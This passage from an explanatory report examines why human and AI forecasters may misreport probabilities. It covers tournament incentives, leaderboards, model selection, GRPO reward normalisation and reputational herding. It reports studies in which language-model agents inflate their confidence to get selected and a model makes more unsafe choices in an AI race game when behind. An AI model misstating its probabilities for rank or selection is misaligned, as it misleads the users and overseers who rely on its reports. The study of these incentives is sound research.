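The result also depends on the two forecasters staying closely matched, and the gap between their total scores tends to grow as questions are added. Suppose one is better by 0.01 Brier points per question on average, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The better forecaster then has about a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, 80% after around 280, and 99% by 2,500. If both know about the gap in skill, the better one has a reason to protect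 the expected lead long before question 2,500.

Adding strong rivals weakens the result for another reason. A forecaster in a large field has to beat the best of the others, who will probably have been lucky. If ten equally skilled entrants have independent totals, the best of any entrant's nine rivals will finish on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. Each entrant is therefore much like a forecaster who is behind. Monroe and colleagues expect the bound to worsen quickly as strong rivals are added, though they have proved the theorem only for two forecasters.

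When a contest has very many entrants, all of them may report extreme forecasts. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) describes equilibria in which every entrant picks an outcome for every question and reports the whole set with certainty, so whoever guesses the whole set correctly wins. These equilibria have at least two entrants on every possible set of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets, so even a short contest would need more than 2,000 entrants, and one with hundreds of questions could never have enough.

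Monroe and colleagues offer a "rough conjecture" about real contests. They think a single forecaster is rarely far ahead, and that a group of good forecasters with a long tail of weaker ones is more typical. They expect both groups to exaggerate in such a field, the leaders because each must beat the best of the other leaders. They cite the accounts of the Kaggle and Astral Codex Ten winners as support, though these are only two cases. They also suspect that exaggeration stops helping weak forecasters in very long contests, because they found no version of it that worked in their numerical experiments.

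### Live leaderboards

Before a contest starts, entrants can only guess whether they will be ahead. A live leaderboard shows them their position, which can have a large effect on their forecasts near the end. Suppose one question remains, two forecasters both believe the event has a 70% chance, and the leader is ahead by 0.3 Brier points.

If the leader honestly reports 0.7, the loss is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The rival, who is 0.3 behind, cannot catch up by reporting 0.7 or even 1, which gains at most 0.09. But reporting 0 gains 0.49 if the event does not happen, so the rival wins the contest 30% of the time. The leader can prevent this by reporting 0.5. The loss is then 0.25 either way, which is too small for the rival to close the gap. The organiser receives forecasts of 50% and 0%, although both forecasters believe the probability is 70%.

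Studies of how rank affects risk-taking in other kinds of contest have had mixed results. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) calls it common wisdom that leaders play safe while followers take more risk. Its examples include mutual fund managers, who made their portfolios riskier when they were below the industry average at mid-year. But it notes that the pattern does not always hold.

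Weightlifting provides unusually direct data on risk-taking because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt, so the risk they choose can be measured separately from their performance. Genakos and Pagliero found in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* that athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, reported that risk-taking increased down to sixth place and then fell towards the bottom. If forecasters behave the same way, the boldest will be those with a realistic chance of catching up.

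*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams in a natural experiment and did not find the expected increase in risk-taking by teams that were behind. In the laboratory, information about rivals seems to matter. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found that people took less risk in repeated tournaments when the experimenters stopped showing them the winner's decisions, and also when there were fewer contestants.

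For language models, the closest evidence comes from a game about AI development rather than forecasting. Players act as competing companies and choose between safe and unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players had a weaker incentive to keep taking risks when they were ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran a similar game with language models. GPT-5-nano made more unsafe choices when it was behind, both with the baseline prompt and with one that gave it a cautious personality. The pattern reversed when the prompt made it more risk-seeking. GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended almost entirely on its assigned personality, whatever its rank. The experimenters did not assign rank at random, so GPT-5-nano's baseline pattern does not show that being behind caused the risk-taking.

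Any conclusion about AI forecasting contests is therefore an inference from theory. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, the top ten bots were too close to separate clearly, so the field looked more like a leading group with a long tail than one dominant entrant and its rivals. If Monroe and colleagues' conjecture is right, strategic developers in that group would have had more reason to exaggerate than to hedge. A developer whose bot had a large lead with a few questions left would have had more reason to hedge. Both incentives were probably weaker than in a single-prize contest, because the developers were competing for shares of a $50,000 pool.

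The bot itself does not need access to the standings. In Metaculus's summer tournament, developers can join at any time, start in the middle of the leaderboard with 0 points, and improve their bots during the contest (Metaculus, 2026). A developer who checks the leaderboard could add a final step that moves every forecast towards or away from 50%, without changing the probabilities the language model produces.

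Many winning bots keep their forecasts between a set maximum and minimum, which resembles hedging but probably has another cause. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises a survey of bot makers from the autumn 2025 tournament. Setting these limits was the practice that best distinguished the more successful winners from the less successful ones, with a correlation of 0.48. The limits reduce the damage from an overconfident error, so they can improve the expected score of a bot in any position. They would be evidence of strategic hedging only if developers tightened them when their bots took the lead.

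Organisers can reduce the incentive to hedge by revealing less about the standings. Monroe and colleagues suggest limiting the information on leaderboards in machine-learning contests, and the organiser of a forecasting tournament could publish the standings late or only at the end. Withholding them might also change how hard people work. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied public leaderboards in online prediction contests and noted that seeing the standings could discourage some entrants enough to quit and spur others to keep improving their entries.

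## How training, selection and instructions could lead an AI system to misreport

A language model receives no prize money, so a contest can distort its forecasts only through what people do with the model or tell it. A developer may adjust the model's probabilities before submitting them. Users and AI companies may compare many models and keep whichever ranks highest. Training may reward a forecast for beating other forecasts. A prompt may also describe the contest, and the model may work out that an honest report is not the best way to win. The model has to reason about the contest only in this last case.

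### Developers who adjust the forecasts

A developer has a reason to adjust a bot's forecasts if rank matters more to them than average score and they can guess roughly what rivals will report. Some systems already contain a step that could make this adjustment, such as the Platt scaling that Alur and colleagues use to correct overly cautious forecasts. Developers normally choose the setting for this step that gives the best average score on past questions. A developer who only wanted to win could instead choose the setting that most often finished first in simulated tournaments, and an outsider reading the code would see the same formula.

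Companies that sell forecasts have a commercial reason to care about rank. Alexander asked two start-ups' systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system answered 7% and Preseen's answered 8.8%. Nobody can check either answer for years, so a customer choosing between the two has to rely on the systems' records on other questions. Those records can include a high place on a public leaderboard or trading profits. At a conference in June 2026, one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

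Trading profit and rank create different incentives. Someone who wants the highest expected profit should trade on their honest probabilities. A start-up that mainly wants publicity has more reason to gamble, because a spectacular gain attracts customers and few people hear about a small account that goes to zero. But gambling alone would rarely produce the gain the founder described, because a trader with no edge has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that many times, however they bet. Even real trading skill does not show that a company would report honestly in a tournament. It could submit exaggerated forecasts there and still sell honest ones, so its customers' interest in accuracy does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

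The evidence that forecasters make such adjustments comes from people. Landgraf, the 2017 Kaggle winner, chose his submission for its chance of winning a prize. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a contestant describes submitting much more cautious probabilities for the last few games than the ones they had calculated. Both contestants worked out an honest forecast and then submitted a different one. A bot's developer could do the same, but it is unclear whether any has.

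### Keeping the top model out of many

Selection can favour misreported forecasts even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good models, and luck independently shifts each model's average Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 0.019 better than its true level and lose that advantage on new questions. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because the top score tends to reflect good luck as well as skill.

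Overconfident models are especially likely to benefit, because their scores depend more on luck. Suppose ten calibrated models have an expected Brier score of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and ten overconfident ones have an expected score of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If their luck is independent, an overconfident model comes first about 87% of the time. When that happens, the company sees a winning score of around 0.18, but the model will average 0.21 on new questions, worse than any of the calibrated models it rejected.

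This works only if the overconfident models make different mistakes. If all ten leaned the same way, their scores would rise and fall together, and one of them would come first only about 19% of the time.

When someone benchmarks many language models with different biases, Paleka and colleagues expect the top one to owe its rank to systematic overconfidence rather than to better forecasting. They compare this to finance, where high-variance strategies can do very well over a fixed period and then fall back.

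Paleka and colleagues were unsure in 2025 whether language models made consistent bets on a hidden common cause, and no later study appears to have tested this directly. A fairly simple test would be to ask a model for the probabilities of many events, then ask again assuming that each candidate in a two-way election wins. An honest forecast should be the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. If the race were even but nearly all of the model's original forecasts matched those it gave assuming one candidate's victory, the model would in effect be betting on that candidate.

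Selection can occur without such bets, as long as scores are noisy, models err in different directions, and someone chooses between them based on one set of questions.

Benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong favour overconfidence even without luck. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that such grading rewards bluffing, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a right answer could earn one point and a wrong answer lose three, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if the model was more than 75% confident. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, but developers build forecasting bots on general-purpose models whose makers compete for high scores on these benchmarks.

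### Training on comparisons between forecasts

Developers can train a language model to forecast by giving it questions about past events, hiding the later news, and rewarding its probabilities with a proper scoring rule. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several answers, each with reasoning and a final probability. The training program scores each answer against the outcome and subtracts the group's mean score. In the standard version, it also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model to make answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative adjusted scores less likely.

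Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that subtracting a group's mean score from each answer's score preserves the incentive of a proper scoring rule. In a group of G answers, each answer's own score makes up 1/G of the mean. The expected adjusted score is therefore (G − 1)/G times the gap between the answer's expected score and the model's average expected score. That factor is the same for every answer, so the honest probability still has the highest expected score.

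Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the result. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 0.7 and 0.9. Their Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.01 if the event happens, and 0.49 and 0.81 if it does not. The table shows the adjusted score of the honest answer, 0.7, and the other answer gets the same score with the opposite sign.

| Adjustment | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
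|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |

If scores are not divided by their standard deviation, the honest answer of 0.7 usually scores slightly lower than 0.9 but sometimes much higher, so its average score is higher. With only two answers, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so dividing by it makes every adjusted score +1 or −1, whatever the size of the gap. Training then favours 0.9 because it scores higher than 0.7 in 70% of cases. A forecaster has the same reason to exaggerate in a single-question contest where only winning counts.

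Larger groups keep some information about margins, but the bias remains. In Bereket and Leskovec's approximation, the division weights each outcome by its probability divided by the typical spread of the group's scores under that outcome. When a model leans towards Yes, its scores usually vary more if the event does not happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for being wrong. If the group is large and its probabilities are close together, the approximation reduces to a simple rule. Training pulls the model towards

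target odds = true odds × odds the model currently reports.

If the true chance is 70% and the model reports 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the model reports 84%, the target rises to 93%, and so on. Unless the true chance is exactly 50%, the target keeps moving until the model reaches the highest or lowest probability it can report.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simulation. They gave a minimal model 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a Yes, and let it answer with any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model ended up answering 99% for categories with a true chance above 50% and 1% for those below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

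They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. A developer who tracked the reward on separate validation questions would probably have noticed, because that reward began to drop early in the gene experiment. Bereket and Leskovec kept training past that point to see where the forecasts would settle, so 0.292 is probably worse than a careful developer would accept.

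In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the division on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to search the news and forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket, then tested it on 230 later ones. Their version of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible answers to a question, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Model | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 |
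| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 |
| Trained on the log score, with the division | 0.779 |
| Trained on the log score, without the division | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the model worse than it was before. A Brier reward produced a similar gap, 0.763 against 0.673, though unusable answers may account for about half of it. The division made the forecasts too confident, but accuracy again did not differ significantly. Ye and colleagues show that, in theory, the division could also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one answer to another.

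A model with this bias would exaggerate regardless of whether it was ahead, behind or not in a tournament. It is unclear how many tournament bots use such models. Several recent forecasting studies dropped the division, but the largest AI companies publish few details of how they train their general-purpose models.

Even subtracting the mean can do harm if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) proves that GRPO then favours answers that lower the others' rewards. A developer could create this situation by rewarding each forecast for the share of its group that it beats. The group's average reward would always be one half, however good the forecasts were, but training would still push the model towards the forecast that wins most often, which is again 0.9 in the example with two answers.

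Gao and colleagues tested their theory on opinion surveys. They trained a model to give each answer as often as people do, using a reward that discouraged repeating other answers in the group. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model concentrate on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group's reward, cut the error to 0.08.

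### Five proper scoring rules as training rewards

Without the division, any proper scoring rule should favour honest reports, but different rules still produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, changing only the rule that set the reward. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and another 965 for testing. The model gave eight answers to each training question. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, because they wanted the strength of the training signal to depend on the scoring rule and not on how much each group of answers varied.

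Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they tried the spherical score and two rules from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
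| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Training on each of the five rules improved the Brier score significantly. For comparison, a forecaster who gave every test question the overall Yes rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Calibration varied more. The model trained on the logarithmic score had less than half the calibration error of the one trained on Beta(8,8), which was not much better calibrated than the untrained model.

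A proper scoring rule gives honest reports the best expected score, but it does not guarantee that limited training will produce honest reports. The Beta(8,8) rule weights errors near a probability of 50% more than 1,000 times as heavily as errors near 10%. Most of the questions resolved No, so many good forecasts would have been low, where this rule provides very little training signal. That may explain the poor calibration.

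The models also reached similar scores in different ways. By a statistical estimate, the one trained on the Brier score got more information from the evidence, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had less random variation in its forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so some of the differences could be chance. They trained the Brier and logarithmic versions with three random seeds each. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), but the best of the six runs was Brier-trained. That run scored 0.1635, while a log-trained run with about half the calibration error scored 0.1638. A company that kept only the top run would have rejected the better-calibrated model over a gap far too small to be meaningful on 965 questions.

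### Telling the model about the contest

A prompt can lead to strategic misreporting if it describes the contest and the model works out which reports would help it win, then submits those instead of its best estimates. Prompts from recent research give models little reason to do this. Ye and colleagues tell the model that a proper scoring rule will grade its forecasts and that both overconfidence and reflexive hedging will worsen its score. Turtel and colleagues ask for a well-calibrated forecast. Neither prompt mentions rivals or prizes. However, a tournament developer could write a very different private prompt, and a bot with search tools might find the contest rules by itself.

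No published experiment appears to have measured how forecasting models change their probabilities when told that only the top score wins. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested a simpler incentive. Six language models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others predicted whether each answer was right. In the control condition, the predictors were told to get as many predictions right as they could. In the betting condition, they started with a million units of an imaginary currency, LLMCoin, and were told to maximise their balance. They could stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, at even odds.

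Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 79.1% in the control condition and 81.5% with betting, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). However, the size of a bet indicated how likely the prediction was to be right. The predictors were right on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, but on only 74% of bets of 1,000 coins or less.

Each model bet alone, with no rivals or leaderboard, so this was not a test of rank prizes. The models also made yes-or-no predictions instead of reporting probabilities. At even odds, the best way to increase the balance is to bet on whichever outcome seems more likely, which is also the honest prediction. If only the model with the largest balance had won, a model that was behind would have had a reason to bet heavily on predictions it was unsure of. The prompts also differed in more than the reward, since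 the control prompt addressed the model as "a careful forecaster" and the betting prompt addressed it as "an expert gambler".

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six AI agents. Each agent reports how likely its contribution is to be relevant, and a coordinator uses the two contributions with the highest reports. The experimenters fixed each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to report again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on selection, agents raised their reports by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

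Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. A proper score doesn't prevent exaggeration here, because selection adds a fixed benefit, b, while overstating a probability by d lowers the expected payoff by only ηd², where η is the weight on the Brier score. An agent therefore gains by exaggerating whenever b is greater than ηd², which is always true if it is close enough to the cutoff.

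Some language models will therefore misstate a probability when the prompt makes it worthwhile. But the agents had an easier problem than an entrant in a forecasting contest, because a higher report always improved their chance of selection, and selection took place before anyone checked the outcome. An entrant has to decide whether to report above or below its own estimate, and by how much, while guessing what rivals will report.

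Models may not be good at working out for themselves when misreporting would benefit them. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, models followed payoffs stated in the prompt, but did so much less when they had to infer the payoffs from the rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied systems that pair participants by their stated preferences. Agents with full information about preferences and quotas could manipulate the result by misreporting, but under one system this often left them worse off.

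An experiment on contest instructions would also have to separate the effects of strategy and tone. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that wording conveying an attitude raised three small models' stated confidence and made it less closely related to their internal probabilities. A prompt about beating rivals to a prize might therefore produce bolder forecasts through its wording alone. Researchers could check this by keeping the prize and tone the same and changing only how far ahead or behind the model is told it is.

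## Reputation and the pull towards or away from the consensus

A forecaster can gain from misreporting even when there is no prize. Analysts and economists win promotions, clients and press coverage by seeming well informed, and the people who judge them may know how only a few of their forecasts turned out. Such a forecaster may stay near the consensus to avoid being wrong alone, or move away from it to look as if they know something others don't. Economists have modelled both behaviours, and the evidence on human forecasters supports moving away from the consensus at least as well as staying near it.

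### Agreeing in order to look skilled

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe managers who copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest in something that may succeed or fail. Each has a private signal, good or bad. A "smart" manager's signal is informative and a "dumb" manager's is noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. The managers care only about how smart employers will think they are after seeing both decisions and the result. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to get the same signal, even when it is wrong, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of the two is dumb.

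Suppose half of all managers are smart, and success and failure are equally likely. Smart managers all get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while a dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. The first manager has invested, so the market infers that the first manager's signal was good. The table gives the market's estimate of the chance that the second manager is smart, if it infers the second manager's signal from the second decision in the same way.

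| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invests as well | 65% | 46% |
| Declines | 53% | 13% |

Being right alone helps a manager's reputation less than being right together, because the disagreement rules out that both managers are smart, and being wrong alone hurts it far more than being wrong together. If the first manager has a good signal and the second has a bad one, the signals cancel, so the second manager thinks success and failure are equally likely. Declining then gives the second manager an average reputation of 33%, and investing gives 56%. Once the market realises that the second manager will invest whatever the signal, it learns nothing from the decision. Its estimate of the chance that the manager is smart then stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. The second manager therefore copies the first, even if the investment loses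 money on average.

In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding does not require smart managers' signals to agree in this special way. The original argument needed that assumption only because the starting odds were balanced so that a manager's signal, by itself, revealed nothing about the manager's ability. If success is slightly more likely from the start, a second manager who sees the first invest still thinks success is the better bet, even with a bad signal. Claiming a good signal is then the best way to look right, even if smart managers' errors are independent.

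### Information cascades

People can also end up behaving identically without caring about reputation. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and each forecaster gets an independent hint that is right two times in three. They answer Yes or No in turn, after hearing all the earlier answers, and follow their own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two say Yes, a third forecaster with a No hint should still put the chance at 67%, because two Yes hints outweigh one No. The third therefore says Yes whatever the hint, and so does everyone after. Abhijit Banerjee and the team of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this effect, called an information cascade, in separate 1992 papers. A hundred Yes answers may reflect only two hints, and if the true answer is No, the first two hints will both be wrong one time in nine.

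Everyone in the cascade is honest. The third forecaster moves exactly as far as the evidence justifies, but others can't tell from a Yes-or-No answer which hint the forecaster received. In reputational herding, by contrast, the forecaster moves further than the evidence justifies in order to keep up appearances.

Cascades are less of a threat when forecasters report probabilities. The third forecaster would report 67% after a No hint and 89% after a Yes hint, so the fourth could tell which hint the third had received, and information would keep accumulating. Similarly, according to Romano in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, cascades rarely occur in markets where prices adjust continuously and traders can choose how much to invest.

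### Analysts who know their own ability

Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, applies similar reasoning to stock analysts, whose pay depends on how able their clients think they are. He shows that analysts tend to forecast earnings closer to prior expectations than their information justifies, and to release forecasts similar to those of earlier analysts. Unlike Scharfstein and Stein's managers, his analysts know something about their own ability, which also gives them a reason to depart from the consensus.

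A simplified version by Ottaviani and Sørensen shows both effects. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and analysts must call it Yes or No. Half the analysts are strong, with signals that are right 80% of the time. The rest are weak, with hunches no better than a coin toss, and each analyst knows which kind they are. A weak analyst who wanted only to be right would ignore the hunch and always say Yes. But if all weak analysts did that, every No would come from a strong analyst, and any weak one could pass as strong by saying No. In equilibrium, with these numbers, weak analysts say Yes about 64% of the time. They say Yes more often than they would by following their hunches, so they look like herders. But they say it much less often than accuracy requires, so by that standard they are anti-herding.

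### Three weights on one private signal

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare a forecaster who wants a reputation with one who wants to win a contest, using the same information for both. Everyone shares a prior belief about a number, such as next year's economic growth, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ. Each forecaster also sees a private signal s, which is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. Precision means one divided by the variance, and the prior has precision ν and the signal precision τ. The honest forecast is a weighted average of s and μ, in which the signal has weight

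τ / (τ + ν).

Suppose the prior is 2% growth with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the signal's error has the same standard deviation. An economist with a signal of 4% weights it and the prior equally, and so expects 3% growth.

In the reputation model, the economist doesn't know their own ability. A judge sees the forecast and, later, the outcome, infers the signal from the forecast, and treats a signal close to the outcome as evidence of skill. If the judge expects honesty, a report of 3% reveals the signal of 4%. But the economist expects growth of 3%, so a signal of 4% will probably look a point too high. The economist would rather seem to have had a signal of 3%, and so reports 2.5%, as an honest economist with that signal would. This gives the real signal a weight of one quarter. In general, the weight is the square of the honest weight. This happens even without a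 rival, because the economist is moving towards what everybody already believed.

In the contest model, a very large number of forecasters compete, and those who are exactly right share the prize. Near the honest forecast, a small move barely changes the chance of being right, because the bell curve is flat at its peak. But moving away from the prior reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the result exaggeration, and for forecasts of a number it amounts to anti-herding. In equilibrium the signal has weight

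(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

which is 0.62 in the example, so the economist reports about 3.24%.

| Precision of the signal | Honest weight | Weight for reputation, if the judge expects honesty | Weight in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the prior's | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Equal to the prior's | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Four times the prior's | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Both distortions depend on a shared prior. If nobody knew anything in advance, there would be no consensus to move towards or away from, and both kinds of forecaster would report their beliefs honestly.

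The reputational shading cannot last if the judge expects it. A judge who expects an economist with a signal of 4% to report 2.5% will infer the signal from the report, which gives the economist a reason to adjust again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium reveals the whole signal. In one equilibrium, the economist uses only two messages, "above expectations" and "below expectations". In the example, a judge would read these as 2.56% and 1.44%. Such forecasts are not biased towards the prior, but the economist's concern for reputation makes them vague.

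In the laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani paid participants for seeming well informed. Participants told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty, as the theory predicts.

Most forecasters probably feel both pressures. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine them by splitting the weight in the forecaster's goals between reputation and the contest. In the growth example, the two distortions cancel when reputation has 20% of the weight. Above that, the forecaster shades the forecast towards the prior, and as reputation's share approaches 50%, the forecast stops revealing anything about the signal.

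Forecasts can differ even when forecasters have no private information. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) studied a contest in which all forecasters know the same things and only the most accurate wins. Marinovic and colleagues explain that when the field is very large, the forecasts end up as widely spread as the prior. In the example, economists who all privately expect 2% would publish forecasts with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Publicity can have the same effect as a prize, since newspapers write about the economist who came closest and not the one who came second.

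Keppo, *Shepherding the Herd*, gives a simpler model for probability forecasts, in which each expert minimises a mixture of forecast error and distance from the other experts. If an expert believes p, the consensus is c, and distance has weight λ, the best report under squared error is (1 − λ)p + λc. An expert who believes 70% and gives a weight of a quarter to a consensus of 50% reports 65%. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Satopää, Jia and Keppo, extends the idea to experts who report probability distributions over a range of values. Herding makes the centres of these distributions too similar and the distributions too wide, so from the forecasts alone the experts would seem to agree closely but be underconfident.

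### Telling herding from shared information

Similar forecasts are weak evidence for any of these explanations. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that investors who all buy the same "hot" stocks may simply have received the same news. Honest forecasters can also agree because their private information is poor. In the growth example, honest economists' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. It would fall to 0.1 points if their signals were either a hundred times less precise than the prior or a hundred times more precise.

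Forecasts should vary less than outcomes even when forecasters are honest, because they leave out whatever nobody could foresee.

A better test uses forecast errors. An honest forecaster uses all available information, so the distance between a forecast and the consensus should not predict whether the forecast will be too high or too low. Suppose the economist with a 4% signal makes many such forecasts. Honest reports of 3% will be too high half the time. Reports of 2.5%, shaded for reputation, will be too high only 24% of the time, and contest reports of 3.24% will be too high 63% of the time. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) used this idea to test whether errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, both when an analyst's information is above prior expectations and when it is below.

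The test must use the consensus at the time of the forecast, because a later consensus includes news the forecaster didn't have and would make an honest forecaster seem to be ignoring it. Forecasters also share surprises. An unexpected recession makes nearly every growth forecast too high, so a thousand forecasts for one year are closer to one observation than to a thousand. It helps to average the share of above-consensus forecasts that turn out too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that turn out too low. The recession raises the first share and lowers the second, so its effects tend to cancel out.

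Even then, the result may not reflect strategy. An economist who honestly overrates their own signal will look like an anti-herder. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2017) shows that standard tests can also indicate herding when there is none, if forecasters differ because of noise or are slow to take in new information.

Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters than in *Business Week*, where economists gave them under their own names. Anonymity ought to help, since nobody can build a reputation in an anonymous survey, but people in the industry told the researchers that forecasters often send these surveys the numbers they have already prepared for publication.

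### Evidence from analysts and economists

The clearest evidence that forecasters are penalized for departing from the consensus comes from analysts' careers. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. New analysts therefore have a reason besides accuracy to stay close to the consensus.

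Analysts seem to respond to reputational incentives. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience and a better record were more likely to make bold forecasts. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding by analysts who had just changed employer, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. Both patterns are consistent with concern for reputation, but analysts who are new to the job, or to a firm's data and colleagues, may also have less private information and so good reason to rely on others' forecasts.

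Tests based on forecast errors mostly find the opposite of herding. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts were further from the consensus than their information justified. This is compatible with analysts responding to career concerns, because the studies make different comparisons. Hong and colleagues compare new analysts with experienced ones, whereas the error tests compare analysts with an honest forecaster. New analysts may anti-herd less than experienced ones.

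Economists show a similar tendency. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth from *Business Week*'s surveys for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private signals a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasters would give them. The estimate is closer to the 0.32 predicted for a pure contest with signals of that quality. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that reputation played no part.

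That estimate is less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests, because the calculation treats the forecasts as independent even though they cover only 33 yearly outcomes. It also treats the public expectation of growth as the same every year, so it counts news available to all the economists as private information. Marinovic and colleagues add that overconfidence would explain the result equally well.

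Other surveys also mostly find anti-herding. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied Bernhardt and colleagues' test to forecasts of annual growth and inflation. Forecasters exaggerated their differences at every horizon except the shortest, where they tended to herd. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found anti-herding in forecasts of housing starts in Canada, Japan and the United States. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding was associated with lower accuracy, which is hard to explain if the bold forecasters simply knew more.

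Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran an experiment with Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. They restricted what randomly selected users could see about randomly selected stocks. Users who saw more of the public information gave less weight to their own. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate, and Estimize later hid other users' forecasts. Da and Huang call users' reduced reliance on their own information herding. Since the individual forecasts improved, however, part of it may have been reasonable updating that also left the crowd with less independent information.

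### Whether AI forecasters face the same judges

All of this evidence concerns people, so it applies to AI only by analogy. A language model has no career to protect, so any similar pressure would have to come from a company that cares how its forecasts look, or from training that rewards forecasts for looking sensible.

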